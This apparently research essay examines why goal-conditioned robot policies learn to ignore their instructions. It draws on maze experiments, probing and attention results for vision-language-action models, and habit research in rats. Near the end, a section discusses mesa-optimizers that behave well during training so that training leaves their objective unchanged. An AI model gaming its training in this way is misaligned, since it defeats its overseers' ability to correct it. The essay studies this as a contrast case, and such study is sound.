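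The guarantee requires that the trainer can create conflict cases and that the reward is correct in them. A simulator may meet both conditions, but imitation learning usually meets neither because it lacks demonstrations of those cases. The nearest equivalent would be to find the scenes where the robot responds least to instructions and ask people to demonstrate unusual tasks there, as the *ReSteer* experiments generated data for states where the instruction had little effect.

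### How many distinguishing levels are enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze, varying α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The last column shows roughly how many distinguishing levels ordinary training needed before the mouse reliably pursued the true goal.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
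| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | 10% |

Below these thresholds, the mouse still did well in ordinary levels and earned a high proxy reward in distinguishing levels, so it was pursuing the wrong goal rather than failing to navigate. Training for much longer made the mouse slightly more robust in Cheese on a Dish, which suggests that unfinished training explained part of the failure there, but probably not most of it.

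The 2% that sufficed in CoinRun would not have been enough in two of these three environments, so a designer can't carry over a safe percentage from one environment to another. The threshold in CoinRun may be lower than 2%, since Langosco and colleagues didn't try shares between 0% and 2%.

The regret-based methods repeatedly estimate the agent's regret in different levels and train it on those where the estimate is high. PLR, the simpler method, can only reuse levels it has already drawn from the training mix, while ACCEL can also edit them. In Cheese in the Corner, both methods prevented the failure at α = 1%, where ordinary training didn't. The strongest combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible return, worked in all three environments at every positive α tested, down to one level in 100,000.

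These methods failed when distinguishing levels were extremely rare or absent, because the adversary had few or none to select. ACCEL could succeed even at α = 0, but only with edits that turned ordinary levels into distinguishing ones.

The second problem was estimating regret. Researchers usually can't calculate the best possible return outside a simple maze, so a practical version uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. In Keys and Chests, this made ACCEL do worse than ordinary training. An agent rarely scores well by luck in a level with few chests, so its highest recorded return can be far below the best possible one. In the kitchen, the same error could let a bad policy persist. If the robot has always fetched the cup when asked for the drawer, its best and current scores on that request are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0 although the true regret is 1.

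Correcting the reward without changing the levels has a similar limit. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, partly trained an agent in the cheese maze, then ran it in mazes with the cheese in random places. They had GPT-4 judge which of its paths were better, built a new reward from these judgments, and used it to finish training the agent on the original levels. The agent's later performance improved for most sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in training, and most of all for a region of size 4. But the new reward didn't help when the cheese was always in the corner during training. We would expect this, because in those levels any reward for reaching the cheese is also a reward for reaching the corner.

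### Does harm appear only when goals and states decouple?

We can make this claim exact. A goal-reading policy and its goal-blind counterpart act alike in any state s where the given goal g is the usual goal h(s), so if one does worse than the other, it must have passed through a state where the two goals differ. This version of the claim is true almost by definition, but it makes "decoupling" cover more than a user making an unusual request.

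One example is a goal that changes partway through a task, as in the *ReSteer* experiments. Once the arm is reaching for the drawer, a request for the cup is a conflict case, even if both instructions are equally common in that scene. This counts as decoupling if the state includes the arm's position as well as the objects on the table.

#### Conflict cases that the policy creates

The robot can also cause the mismatch itself. Suppose someone asks for the cup in scene A, as usual, but the arm knocks the cup out of view. The camera now shows little except the drawer in the background, so the scene resembles B. A robot that ignores the goal may open the drawer, while one that reads it has reason to look for the cup. This combination of view and instruction is new, so the exact version of the claim still holds. But the user's request was ordinary, so harm can occur without an unusual request.

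Lian and colleagues' vision-only model did somewhat worse than the ordinary one even on two suites where the scene reveals the task at the start. One possible reason is that an arm that drifts off course may reach positions from which the image no longer identifies the task. The instruction may also have helped the ordinary model learn better movements, and the success rates can't distinguish between the two explanations.

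Shah and colleagues describe agents that bring about such a change without any error. In one example, an agent needs shields during short training episodes because monsters attack it. In longer episodes, it should collect apples once the monsters are gone, but it keeps collecting shields. In another, an agent that never stops learning discovers how to chop trees quickly and drives them to extinction, although it would have done better to harvest them slowly. This second example has no separate test phase, and the companion post argues that none is needed, because whenever a system acts, its earlier experience serves as training and the present situation as the test. Neither agent had a goal input, but a goal-conditioned policy could change its surroundings in the same way until they no longer suggest the goal it was given.

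New surroundings can also break the link between states and goals, even when the goals stay the same. If the owner repaints the kitchen or moves the camera, the robot may no longer recognize which scene it is in. A clear, ordinary instruction would then be the best remaining guide to the task, but a robot that ignores its goal input couldn't use it.

#### Tests that miss the neglect

The other proposed exception is that ordinary tests can't reveal the neglect, so a developer may sell a robot as controllable when it isn't. This happens while every instruction matches its scene, so it is distinct from decoupling. It doesn't make the robot's actions worse, but it leaves people with a mistaken belief that the robot is controllable, which leads to harm if someone relies on an instruction that conflicts with the scene.

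A robot with a completely goal-blind policy can't signal through its own uncertainty that something is wrong, because its action probabilities depend only on the scene and are the same whether or not the instruction fits. Trinh and colleagues saw a related problem in CoinRun. Their agent asked for help whenever its action probabilities were uncertain, which mostly happened at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better.

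The robots that Jiang and colleagues studied might be easier to monitor, since their internal representations encode which object was requested. A separate program could identify that object from the policy's representations or from the instruction, and stop the arm if it started moving toward something else.

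## Whether the behavior thereby acquires a fixed goal

If a robot fetches the cup whatever anyone asks, fetching the cup seems to have become its goal, and one that no instruction can change. The argument behind this impression has four steps:

1. The policy ignores its goal input g.
2. It therefore acts as a policy pursuing the context-typical goal h(s) would act.
3. It therefore has h(s) as its goal.
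4. Its goal therefore no longer answers to instructions.

The first step is a matter of degree, since policies that mostly ignore a new instruction still follow it now and then.

The second step is safe only in the training scenes. A policy that pursues the cup and one that has only learned the usual movement can both reproduce every demonstration. But if the cup slides across the table, the first should follow it, while the other will make its usual movement and miss.

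The third step goes from the policy acting as if it had a goal to the policy having one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses "behavioral objective" for whatever a system's behavior appears to optimize. The paper points out that even a bottle cap arguably has such an objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. The robot certainly has a goal in this sense, but we learn nothing new about the robot by saying so.

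The conclusion about instructions doesn't depend on the two middle steps. If the policy ignores g, a user can't redirect it through g, whether or not it has a goal of its own. Calling h(s) its goal adds the prediction that the robot will find another way to the same result when the usual way fails. It may also suggest that the robot will resist attempts to change it, which is much harder to support.

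### A fixed rule from contexts to goals

In the kitchen, training fixes only the function h, so the goal-blind robot's task still changes with its surroundings. A user who knows this could steer the robot by rearranging the scene, for example by hiding the cup. Fang and colleagues did something similar when they removed the habitual object from the table.

The rule amounts to a single goal only if h(s) was the same in every training context. That was true in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Part of the goal can also stay the same while the rest varies. In LIBERO-Object, every instruction is to pick up an object and place it in the basket. The object varies from scene to scene, so a policy trained only on this suite could acquire a different target for each scene and the same destination for all of them.

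We could describe any such rule as the single goal of doing whatever is usual in the current kitchen. By that standard, the goal-reading robot also has a single fixed goal, to do whatever the instruction asks. Neither rule changes after training. The difference is that a user can easily change the instruction but usually can't change the kitchen.

### A means that every instruction required

Training can also fix a single goal when the instructions vary freely. Suppose everything in the kitchen is locked, so the robot must pick up a key before it can carry out any of ten instructions, each equally likely in every scene. The scene then gives no information about the goal, so H(G|S) is at its maximum of 2.30 nats. But until the robot has the key, the correct movement is the same for all ten instructions, so I(A;G|S) is zero in those states.

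If a user now asks the robot to wipe the table, which requires no key, the robot may fetch the key anyway, even if it otherwise reads its instructions correctly. Varying the ten instructions more evenly wouldn't have prevented this, because the robot could only have learned when not to fetch the key from an instruction for which the key was useless.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* measured something like this in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it navigated a grid one step at a time. When the grid contained a key but no door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves went toward it. In grids with two equally short paths, one of which passed a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The prompt explained what keys and doors do, which may have made the key seem relevant.

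The key was more a distraction than a rival goal, since the agent still reached its destination in 98.9% of the runs without a door. A habit of fetching a key adds one detour. Langosco and colleagues' agent in Keys and Chests was a more serious case, because it kept collecting keys after it had enough to open every chest. An agent that pursues keys for their own sake may never get to the task.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines the same confusion in reward functions. In its example, the reward function mixes the human's means with the human's ends, and even a slight mixture makes an agent that optimizes it perform badly by the true reward. In the locked kitchen, the confusion can arise without a faulty reward function, because the reward could be correct for all ten instructions and still never show that the key is only a means.

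### Three meanings of "fixed"

People could mean at least three things when they say that a goal-blind policy's goal is fixed:

- The policy's actions don't respond to g. A tester can check this by changing the instruction and leaving the scene alone.
- The network represents g, but this representation doesn't control what the policy does. To check this, a researcher has to look inside the network.
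- Nothing like a goal remains, only responses to states. Scene A triggers one movement and scene B another, and neither depends on what the movement achieves.

A network might store the requested goal without using it, while its movements just respond to the scene. If we know only that the requested goal doesn't affect its behavior, we can't tell whether the network pursues the usual goal or just responds to its surroundings.

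### An instruction that is encoded but rarely decides

Jiang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how neglected instructions affect a robot policy. In each of ten LIBERO-Object scenes, they changed only which object the instruction named, trying five others that the robot could see and reach. They ran similar tests in six real scenes. The table shows how often each policy made a committed attempt at the newly requested object and at the original one.

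| Setting | Policy | Went for requested object | Completed requested task | Went for old object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% |

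When π0.5 went for the requested object in simulation, it completed the task nearly nine times in ten. These may have been the easier cases, but they suggest that it failed mostly because it didn't go for the requested object, rather than because it lacked the skill to complete the task.

#### Corrupted instructions

Jiang and colleagues also corrupted the instructions in two ways and measured success on the original task. One version replaced the names of objects with random nouns. The other replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, such as one about a purple whale resting next to a clock.

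| Suite | Instruction | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | original | 98.2% | 98.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Object | random nouns | 96.6% | 94.4% | 92.6% | 83.4% |
| LIBERO-Object | random sentence | 64.9% | 52.8% | 87.0% | 49.2% |
| LIBERO-Goal | original | 98.0% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| LIBERO-Goal | random nouns | 81.5% | 75.2% | 49.0% | 61.4% |
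| LIBERO-Goal | random sentence | 11.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 12.0% |

None of these policies is strictly goal-blind, because a goal-blind policy would score the same in all three rows of a suite. In LIBERO-Object, though, they respond to the wrong changes in the instruction. Only the object's name varies between instructions in this suite, yet replacing it lowered π0.5's score by less than two percentage points. A random sentence lowered it by 33 points, probably because it was so unlike anything in the policy's robot training.

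The same policies depend heavily on the instruction in LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task. On RoboTwin 2.0, the set of tasks for two-armed robots, random nouns reduced success in standard scenes by 11% to 17% of its original level, and random sentences reduced it by 30% to 45%.

To see where the instruction has its effect, Jiang and colleagues gave each policy the same images with different instructions and read off the actions its intermediate layers predicted. Random sentences changed these predictions most, followed by the names of other objects in the scene, then the names of absent objects. The analysis used one successful run per policy and measured how far the predicted action moved, but not whether it moved toward the requested object.

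#### What the probes found

Jiang and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly both before and after fine-tuning on the robot tasks, so fine-tuning hadn't erased that information.

But the probes read the network's activity averaged over the words of the instruction. One of those words names the object, so a probe could succeed by recovering a word the network had just received. A probe of the part that generates movements would be more informative, because it could show whether the requested object's identity reaches that part.

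A successful probe wouldn't show that the policy uses the information the probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that a network can encode properties that its task doesn't require. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects and found that replacing activity in the middle layers changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from certain parts of the network, but replacing the activity in those parts no longer changed the answer.

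A stronger test would erase the requested goal from the part of the policy that generates actions and measure how performance changes. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) recommends starting with a task that a model can solve only by using the property in question. For robots, LIBERO-Goal is such a task. If the erasure ruined performance there but made no difference in LIBERO-Object, the policy would be using the goal in one kind of scene and not in the other. The erasure would also need checking, since such methods can leave some of the information behind or damage other information (*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, 2024).

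#### Attention and the organization of the network

Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of input contributes, through the network's attention layers, to the actions it generates. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO, about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0 and 9.7% on the real robot. For GR00T N1.7, it was 18.5% to 23.4% on LIBERO, about 12% on RoboTwin 2.0 and 13.5% on the real robot. Images or the robot's own position contributed more than the instruction.

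These shares are a poor guide to how much the instruction controls behavior. The instruction's share for π0.5 barely varied across LIBERO, but with a random sentence, the model's success rate was 78.6% on LIBERO-Long and 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal. Random nouns did much more harm on RoboTwin 2.0, where the instruction's share was tiny, than on LIBERO-Object, where it was about a quarter.

In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the object's name stayed on the tomato sauce, which π0.5 then picked up. Before fine-tuning, instructions for the same object produced similar activity in the network across different scenes, but afterwards activity in the middle layers depended mostly on the scene. Jiang and colleagues say that neither finding establishes a cause.

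The results fit best with a network that represents the instructed goal but rarely uses it to choose an object. They rule out complete insensitivity to the instruction. They can't show whether the policy pursues the old object or only repeats a movement, because the old object is still in its old place when the scene is unchanged.

### Acting for an outcome or responding to a cue

Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats. When a hungry rat presses a lever that delivers food, it might be doing so to get the food, or the sight of the lever might trigger a well-practiced response. The behavior is the same in both cases as long as the rat wants the food.

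Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two by making the food unattractive. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had earned and others an equally strong aversion to the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but gave them no food.

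The rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed the lever less. The lever delivered nothing during the test, so they couldn't have learned there that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They must have combined their knowledge that the lever produced that food with the food's new value. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation, and they usually classify pressing that continues after it as a habit.

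#### When habits form

Practice can turn an action into a habit, but the predictability of the reward also matters. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments in which rats pressed a lever whenever a tone sounded. Rats that earned food during every tone developed a habit, while rats that earned it during only half of the tones did not, although both groups had earned food equally often.

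This loosely resembles a policy that stops using its goal input when the scene always predicts the goal, but the tone predicted a reward, not which of several goals to pursue. The effect also disappeared when the cue was the insertion of the lever into the cage, because habits then formed either way.

Habits have been hard to produce in laboratory experiments on people. An early experiment by Tricomi and colleagues found that people trained for three days, but not those trained for one, kept pressing a key for food they no longer wanted. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reported five failed attempts to produce habits through repetition, two of which used Tricomi and colleagues' task.

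Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that some participants appeared to act out of habit only because they still wanted the food. They replaced the food with money and turned one of the rewards into a loss. Among 107 participants, extra training made no difference, and most people responded sensibly to the change. Habit-like behavior was more common among those for whom the devaluation was less effective, including people who had misunderstood the instructions.

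Failing to respond to devaluation is weak evidence of a habit unless the experimenter knows that the devaluation worked. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, add that it is only negative evidence, and argue that a test should also show directly that a particular cue controls the response.

#### A devaluation test for a policy

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a version of the test for artificial agents. Two identical copies of an agent learn from reward which response earns which outcome, one with brief training and the other with long training. The experimenter then makes one outcome worthless and tests both copies without feedback. Schulz and Scheuber recommend checking whether the agent retains information about what each response earns and, if the network has a separable pathway from cue to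 response, disabling it. If the agent then stops responding for the worthless outcome, the pathway was overriding that information.

For the kitchen robot, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Rats | Kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Pressing a lever earns one food, and another is free | Fetching the cup in scene A earns a point |
| Devaluation | The earned food becomes aversive | The robot watches a person deliver the cup, and loses a point each time |
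| Control group | The free food becomes aversive | The robot loses points when the person delivers a plate |
| Test | The lever returns, but no food comes | The robot returns to scene A, with no rewards and no further learning |
| Sign of acting for the outcome | Less pressing than in the control group | Less fetching than in the control group |

During devaluation, the robot watches without acting so that it can't learn to avoid the grasping movement. Before the final test, the experimenter should check that the robot now predicts that a delivered cup will bring a loss.

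Telling the robot that nobody wants the cup any more, which Schulz and Scheuber allow for, would not show whether a policy that neglects instructions is pursuing the cup or responding to the scene. The robot would keep fetching the cup in either case, because the message would have no effect.

Many imitation-trained robots use a policy that maps images straight to movements. Such a policy would fail the devaluation test because it has no estimate of what a delivered cup is worth, so devaluation has nothing to change. This supports the view that the policy only responds to states, but the conclusion follows from its design and doesn't require an experiment.

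For imitation-trained policies, a more useful test is to change the scene so that the usual movement no longer produces the usual result. The experimenter could move the cup, block the usual path, or put an identical cup where the robot normally delivers it. A policy that pursues the result should adjust, and perhaps do nothing if the result is already there. The LIBERO-PRO tests in which objects changed places are close to this test. π0.5 failed most of them, which suggests that much of its usual success depended on familiar positions, though unfamiliar layouts may also have made the task harder.

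A policy could ignore its instructions and still pass such tests. It would then pursue the cup flexibly in scene A whatever anyone asked, and this case best fits the term "fixed goal". Conversely, a policy might always respond to the word "cup" with the same movement, even if the cup has moved, so that the instruction is just another cue.

### An objective in the parameters or in the input

Hubinger and colleagues offer another way to describe what a goal-blind policy lacks. They study learned systems that are optimizers, meaning that they search internally through possible plans or actions for ones that score well on an objective they represent. They call this objective the mesa-objective, to distinguish it from the base objective, which training uses to score the system.

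Information about the base objective can enter the system in two ways. Training can adjust the parameters until the mesa-objective matches the base objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call internalization. The information can also arrive through the system's inputs and become part of its model of the world. In that case, training can also make the system's objective "point to" that information, so that the system pursues whatever the information specifies.

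A goal-reading policy has something like a pointer. Its parameters contain the rule "do the task given in the goal input", and the input specifies the task. A goal-blind policy's parameters contain the rule h, which already specifies the usual task for each scene. Changing only the instruction therefore changes the goal-reading policy's task but not the goal-blind policy's.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a pointer can be shorter to describe than a stored goal, because the environment supplies part of the objective, but that using it takes more computation each time. The kitchen robot needs little memory to store its two usual tasks. For a household robot with thousands of contexts, "obey the instruction" may be far shorter than a list of habits, although a network might compress the list into a few rules such as "if there is a cup, fetch it". The argument is informal and isn't enough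 to predict which policy a given training run will produce.

The comparison is also only an analogy. Hubinger and colleagues mean an objective that a system uses to search among plans, and none of the robot experiments shows such a search. A goal-blind robot's parameters may encode only a set of learned reactions.

### Why a goal-blind policy may have no goal to defend

A goal-blind robot can be said to have a goal without planning to protect it. Hubinger and colleagues describe how a system might behave well in training so that training won't change its objective. They argue that this requires an objective that extends beyond the next parameter update, some understanding of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will eventually end. A goal-blind robot can fetch the wrong cup for years without meeting any of these conditions or representing the fact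 that anyone could retrain it.

The one real similarity is that training can leave both problems uncorrected. Once a system of the kind they describe cooperates fully with training, its performance no longer depends on its own objective, so training does little to change that objective, which becomes "effectively locked in". Under exact coupling, training also doesn't teach a policy to use an instruction it neglects, since using it wouldn't lower the loss. But here the cause is the data. A single demonstration of the drawer task in scene A gives the goal-blind policy a high loss, and the policy has no strategy for avoiding the correction.

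Someone who still prefers to speak of goals can reply that goals don't require planning or self-protection, and that attributing a goal is justified if it predicts behavior better than a list of reactions does. That standard is reasonable, but applying it requires tests in which the two predictions differ. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness* reports some tests of this kind, in which reflecting, rotating or transposing the grids, or swapping the start and the destination, produced no significant change in the agent's performance. If a goal-blind robot could still bring the cup in a mirrored kitchen, by a mirrored route, it would be useful to say that its goal in that scene was to fetch the cup. If it reached for the side where the cup used to be, it would be more accurate to say it had learned a movement.

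The distinction also affects what could go wrong. A robot that pursues the cup may get around a closed door or an object in its path, even one that a user put there to stop it. A robot that only repeats a movement is easier to block, but it may knock over whatever has taken the cup's place.

### Whether the neglect can be reversed

Bouton's experiments with rats suggest that a habit need not erase the goal-directed behavior that came before it. Rats that had developed a habit in one chamber often became sensitive to the value of the food again when he and his colleagues tested them in a different chamber. Unexpected food had the same effect. Bouton compares this to a Sunday when he meant to go to the grocery store, set off for his laboratory instead, and corrected his route once he noticed.

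Robot policies depend on context in a similar way. The network that Xie and Alanwar trained on all of LIBERO ignored changed instructions in LIBERO-Object but followed them in LIBERO-Goal, so it could still use its goal input, at least for tasks it had trained on in that scene.

Changing a network's internal activity can sometimes recover an ability without retraining. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) tested this on a robot that navigates by written instructions. When an operator saw the robot failing, the researchers added a fixed pattern to its network's activity that made it reason before acting, and it recovered in 59.3% of cases. This is only indirect evidence, because the pattern wasn't designed to make the robot follow an instruction it was ignoring. A more direct experiment would find the difference in activity between scenes where a policy follows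 the instruction and scenes where it doesn't, then add that difference where the instruction has no effect.

Retraining can also restore sensitivity to instructions, as it did in the *ReSteer* experiments with contrasting data. This doesn't show that the policy could read instructions before retraining, because a policy that had never been able to might learn to do so from the same data. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* makes a similar distinction between what a model already uses and what it could learn to use after fine-tuning.

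To tell whether a policy is recovering the ability to follow instructions or learning it for the first time, researchers could compare two policies that perform the usual tasks equally well. The first would start as a network that follows instructions, then train on data where the scene predicts the instructions until it ignores them. The second would learn the same movements without ever receiving an instruction. Researchers would then train both on the same demonstrations of unusual requests in some scenes and test them in others. If the first policy needed far fewer demonstrations, its earlier training had probably suppressed its ability to follow instructions without removing it.

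Testing in other scenes matters because a policy can memorize exceptions. A few demonstrations of unusual tasks improved Fang and colleagues' π0.5, but the tests used the same tasks in the same scenes, so the policy may have memorized them. A third copy of the policy should receive extra demonstrations of the usual tasks, to show how much of any improvement comes from additional training alone.

The researchers should then train the recovered policy on coupled data again to see whether it gradually goes back to ignoring the goal input while its training loss stays the same.
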